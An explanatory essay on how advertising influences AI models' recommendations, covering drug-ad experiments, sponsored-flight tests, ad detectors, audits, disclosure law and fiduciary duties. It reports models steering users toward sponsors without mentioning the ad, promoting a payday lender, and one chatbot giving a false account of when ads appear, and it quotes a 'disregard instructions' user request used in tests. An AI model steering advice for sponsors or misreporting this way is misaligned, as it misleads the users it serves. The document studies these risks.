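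Drug ads can change which treatments AI models recommend even when the ads are clearly labelled. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 AI models 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each case came either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug ad. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the rate rose from zero to 100%.

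The two versions differed only in the ad. In Li's shopping trials, telling GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from one product did not change its recommendations. An ad also makes claims about the product, which may be why it can sway a model that hasn't been told to favour the sponsor.

The ads often shifted recommendations among clinically appropriate drugs and did not clearly increase recommendations of poor treatments. An inspector looking only for bad advice would therefore have missed much of the effect. The ads' influence was also hard to see in the answers, since models explicitly mentioned the ad in only 29.9% of a subset of free-text responses. The experiment did not measure whether patients or doctors acted on the advice.

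Separating the model from the ads has a drawback for users, because a model with no access to the ads can't reliably answer questions about them. When an AdExchanger reporter asked ChatGPT why no ads were appearing, it replied that ads were shown only on mobile devices. OpenAI said this was untrue.

Commercial influence can also reach an answer through outside tools, such as a shop's product search, which assistants increasingly use and whose results they read. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 publicly reachable tool servers in November 2026 and found evidence of ads on 579 of them (0.57%). Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads it examined carried an explicit sponsored label. Even when a label is present, the model may leave it out of its answer. The paper proposes a standard tag on each paid item, which the app could display regardless of what the model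 writes.

Commercial influence can also reach an assistant's answers through web pages. An assistant that takes no money from airlines could still repeat the advice of a website that does. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, reports an analysis of 106,758 citations in AI answers, in which 25.4% of the cited pages disclosed affiliate or other paid ties. An affiliate page earns a commission when a reader buys through its links. The analysis comes from someone who sells article placements and so has an interest in showing that such pages matter.

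### What an outside check would need

Qiu and Mei set three practical requirements for trustworthy commercial influence. Outsiders must be able to identify that an intervention took place, estimate what the answer would have been without it, and contest its effect, for instance by opting out. For an assistant that promises independent answers, an auditor would need several kinds of evidence:

- **Paired queries**, identical except that ads are on in one and off in the other, can show whether running ads changes the answers.
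- **System prompts** can expose a written instruction to favour a sponsor.
- **Logs** of everything the model received before each answer can show whether ad text leaked in, including through tools.
- **Training records** can show whether the operator rewarded the model for clicks or sales.

Outsiders can run the paired queries without the operator's help, but small effects take many answers to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly this many answers in each group:

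$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

About 1,140 answers per group would be enough to detect whether ads had doubled the rate at which answers mention the advertiser, from 2% to 4%. Detecting a rise from 4% to 4.5% would take about 25,500 per group. A real audit would need more, because repeated answers to the same question are not fully independent. That is still feasible, since the academic audit of ChatGPT's ads described by Communicate Online covered more than 127,000 conversations.

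Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of ads in a live chatbot, by Emma Lurie and colleagues. Lurie's team examined who saw ads, what the ads promoted and whether they were separate from the answers. No published audit appears to have tested whether ads change a live assistant's answers.

An audit also describes only the assistant the auditors tested. The operator can change the model or the system prompt the next day, and Southern has counted four changes to OpenAI's ad rules in less than six months. Audits would therefore have to be frequent, and preferably unannounced, to catch changes made since the last one. University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising is central to the business. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants regulators to require regular independent audits and strict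 separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the model, and to prohibit paid influence over answers. Operators would have to give auditors confidential prompts, and logs would need protection because they contain users' conversations.

### Asking for a comparison

Users can also protect themselves by changing what they ask. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment, adding one of four requests to the customer's message. Each request was no longer than about thirty tokens (words or word fragments). The table shows how often the models still recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight.

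| Request added to the message | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| First list every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

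The last request cut the rate 47-fold on the open-weight models and to zero on the two OpenAI models. One model, IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro, still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time. The result did not depend much on which of three AI judges classified the replies. The request also worked better than an operator's system prompt telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer, which lowered the rate from 45% to 26%.

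The title *Just Ask for a Table* overstates the table's role. The request also tells the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was always more expensive. On the open-weight models, the instruction to pick the cheapest flight worked nearly as well without a table. Maier and colleagues did not test a table alone, so the table may have added little.

A user who knows that price is what matters can tell the assistant to choose by price, but someone choosing a mattress or a family holiday often can't reduce the decision to one number. If the assistant decides which features to compare in a table, it can still favour the sponsor. The models also received exactly two flights, while a real assistant may search thousands and leave the best one out of its table.

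Harmful products are a further exception. The same models promoted a lender almost every time in the payday-loan test, where Maier and colleagues did not try the added requests. They argue that people in financial distress cannot compare offers, so only safety training would protect them. A table could also make matters worse by presenting two predatory lenders as the available choices.

Typing the request takes a few seconds, but no one has tested it on users, who would have to remember it at the right moment. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching it in schools. It may also stop working once operators respond with firmer instructions. Wu's prompts only suggested favouring sponsors, and models generally give a system prompt priority over a user's message, so a stronger prompt might override the request.

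### Software that detects ads

A program could check an assistant's answers for advertising and either warn the user or remove the ads. It would have to recognise ads by their wording. Ordinary ad blockers mostly recognise them by web address, and EasyList, a widely used blocklist, matched only 4.5% of the ad links that Pouryousef and colleagues found.

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained detectors on answers from AI search engines, some with ads inserted by other models. To imitate advertisers trying to escape detection, they then had newer models write ads in styles the detectors had not been trained on. The ads were either overt or covert, and appealed to either emotion or reason.

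The best detector, which is based on a language model called ModernBERT and takes each word's context into account, still caught about 99% of the covert ads. Detectors light enough to run easily on a user's device did much worse. One of them, a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision rules, caught 91% of the ads in the original test but only 43% of the newer covert ones.

False alarms matter too if ads are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers contain a covert ad. At the error rates in this test, the best detector would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 20 clean answers. The random forest would catch 43 and wrongly flag about 530, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

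The ads were all synthetic, and each was inserted into an existing answer. An assistant can steer users without inserting anything. If it recommends the sponsor's flight and accurately praises its short connection, the wording could be identical to honest advice. Qiu and Mei make the same point about earlier detectors, which researchers had tested on inserted text but not on subtler framing. Heineking and colleagues measured only how well the software worked, so it is unknown whether its warnings would help people choose better. A missing warning could increase trust in steered advice, as with labels that cover only some content.

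### Second opinions, thinking first and feedback

Users can also ask a rival assistant, which may have different sponsors, and comparing the answers can reveal that one assistant is steering them. If the two recommend different flights, the user at least has a second option to compare. Experiments on human advisers support the idea, since Robertson found that disclosure improved estimates when people could also get unbiased advice. However, those people had an adviser known to be unbiased, while a rival assistant may have its own sponsors.

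The two assistants may share a sponsor, since a large advertiser can buy space from several operators. In Deda's data, Booking.com placed 62.57% of ChatGPT's travel ads. Both assistants may also draw on the same affiliate pages. Yazan's experiment did not establish whether consulting several AI tools makes people more accurate, and no experiment appears to have tested whether a second assistant protects people from sponsored advice.

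Designers can also make users think before they see the assistant's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways to do this, including asking people to decide first and making them wait for the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Users liked the most effective designs least, so operators that compete for users' approval have little reason to adopt them.

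The AI in that experiment had no sponsor, and neither extra thought nor a fallibility warning reveals the options an assistant left out. Writing down a budget and the longest acceptable connection before asking might help more, because it would make it harder for the assistant to change what the shopper wants. This is a guess that no one seems to have tested on commercial advice.

Timely feedback helped Jones's participants stop following a bad assistant, but buyers seldom get any. An independent service could supply some by showing the cheapest comparable flight just before the user pays, which the seller's own assistant has no obvious reason to do. Price-comparison sites already do much of this, and Maier and colleagues predict that they will limit how much more sponsored products can cost. This prediction applies much better to prices than to quality.

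### Rules against deceptive advertising

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive commercial practices. Advertisers must disclose clearly and conspicuously that an ad is an ad. The FTC's endorsement guides also call for disclosure of payments that would affect how people judge a recommendation. A company that secretly took money to have its assistant recommend an airline would very probably break these rules.

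A steered answer with a clear label probably would not break a law against deceiving consumers, provided that what it says is true and the overall impression is not misleading. The labelled bookseller in Salvi's experiment might well have complied with such a law, even though it persuaded more than half of its users to choose a sponsored book. A regulator could argue that it created a false impression by unfairly playing down the other books, but would have to show that its criticism of them was misleading.

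The European Union's Digital Services Act is more specific. Under Article 26, as Pouryousef and colleagues summarise it, a platform must mark every ad as advertising, name the party behind it and give users the reason they are seeing it. A label that says only "Sponsored" does not meet this requirement. A label with all three pieces of information would satisfy the article even if the answer were steered, because the article regulates how users identify ads, not the quality of the advice.

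It is also unclear how far Article 26 covers assistants. It applies to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information from their users and spread it to the public. A private conversation with an assistant does not obviously fit that definition. EU consumer law separately bans companies from hiding paid placement in search results, but companies can satisfy that rule too by disclosing the placement.

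The Act could help with auditing because it requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year, and gives approved researchers a way to access those services' data. But these audits check compliance with the Act, which contains no general duty to give unbiased advice.

Disclosure rules are relatively cheap to follow, and an outsider can often check compliance by looking at the screen. The main objection to relying on them is that they require labels, which did little to protect Salvi's readers. The rules do at least make secret sponsorship risky for an operator.

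### A duty of loyalty

A stronger law could make the operator put the user's interests first, as lawyers and some financial advisers must. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* points out that assistants owe users no such duty today. The existing duties show what one might require:

- Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may accept payment from someone other than the client only if the client gives informed consent and the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's judgement.
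- American investment advisers must act in the client's best interest. They must either eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

An answer that steered a traveller to a worse flight would fail both standards even if it were labelled, because the payment would have changed the advice. A commission that didn't change the advice could pass if the traveller understood and accepted it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* takes the stricter view that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if it does no harm, which would leave less room for such commissions.

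The duty's effect depends largely on what counts as consent. If accepting the terms of service were enough, the duty would amount to a disclosure rule, and few people read the disclosures. A duty that users could not waive would protect them better, but operators would lose commission income and might make assistants more cautious to avoid lawsuits.

Lina Khan and David Pozen make the most serious objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), which discusses a similar proposal for social media companies. They argue that a company whose profits depend on exploiting its users cannot be loyal to them while its directors also owe duties to shareholders. Calling it a fiduciary could make it look trustworthy and weaken the case for changing its business model. Supporters can reply that the law could put the duty to users first. But a court would still have to establish what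 the assistant would have recommended without the payment, which would require the same access to prompts, logs and training records as an audit.

No one has tested how such a duty would change an assistant's answers or its users' choices.

### Paying to avoid ads

An operator that earns its money from users has less reason to please sponsors. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users avoid ads by paying for a higher plan, such as Plus or Pro, or by accepting fewer messages on the Free plan. Search Engine Journal notes that subscribers to Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, have to upgrade to avoid ads.

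Few people pay for the higher plans. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a reported 35 million Plus and Pro subscribers in October 2025, about 4% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. Forrester polled 409 users of AI answer services, and 83% said they would keep using free versions that carried ads. Forrester expects 6% to move to a paid plan.

The strongest objection to relying on paid, ad-free plans is that protection then depends on income. SE Ranking saw signs of this divide when it advertised its marketing software in ChatGPT. According to Deda, the ads drew 1,263 clicks in about two weeks but very few sign-ups, and the company thinks the professionals it wanted to reach mostly pay for ad-free plans. If answers on ad-supported plans ever began to steer users, they would mainly affect people who can't or won't pay.

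Britain faced a similar problem with human financial advisers, and at the end of 2012 its regulator banned commissions on new retail investment advice, so clients had to pay for advice themselves. The ban removed a conflict of interest, but poorer savers could not easily buy the commission-free advice. An official review in 2016 found that advice was often not cost-effective for people with small sums to invest.

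Anyone on the Free plan can accept fewer messages instead of paying, which weakens the objection, though heavy users lose more this way than occasional ones. A free assistant without ads also avoids the problem for as long as other income supports it, as it does now for Claude.

No published experiment has compared the quality of shopping advice on ad-supported and ad-free plans. If ads appear beside answers but don't influence them, paying for an ad-free plan removes a distraction without changing the advice. If the pursuit of ad income had biased the training of a model used on every plan, subscribers would get biased advice too.
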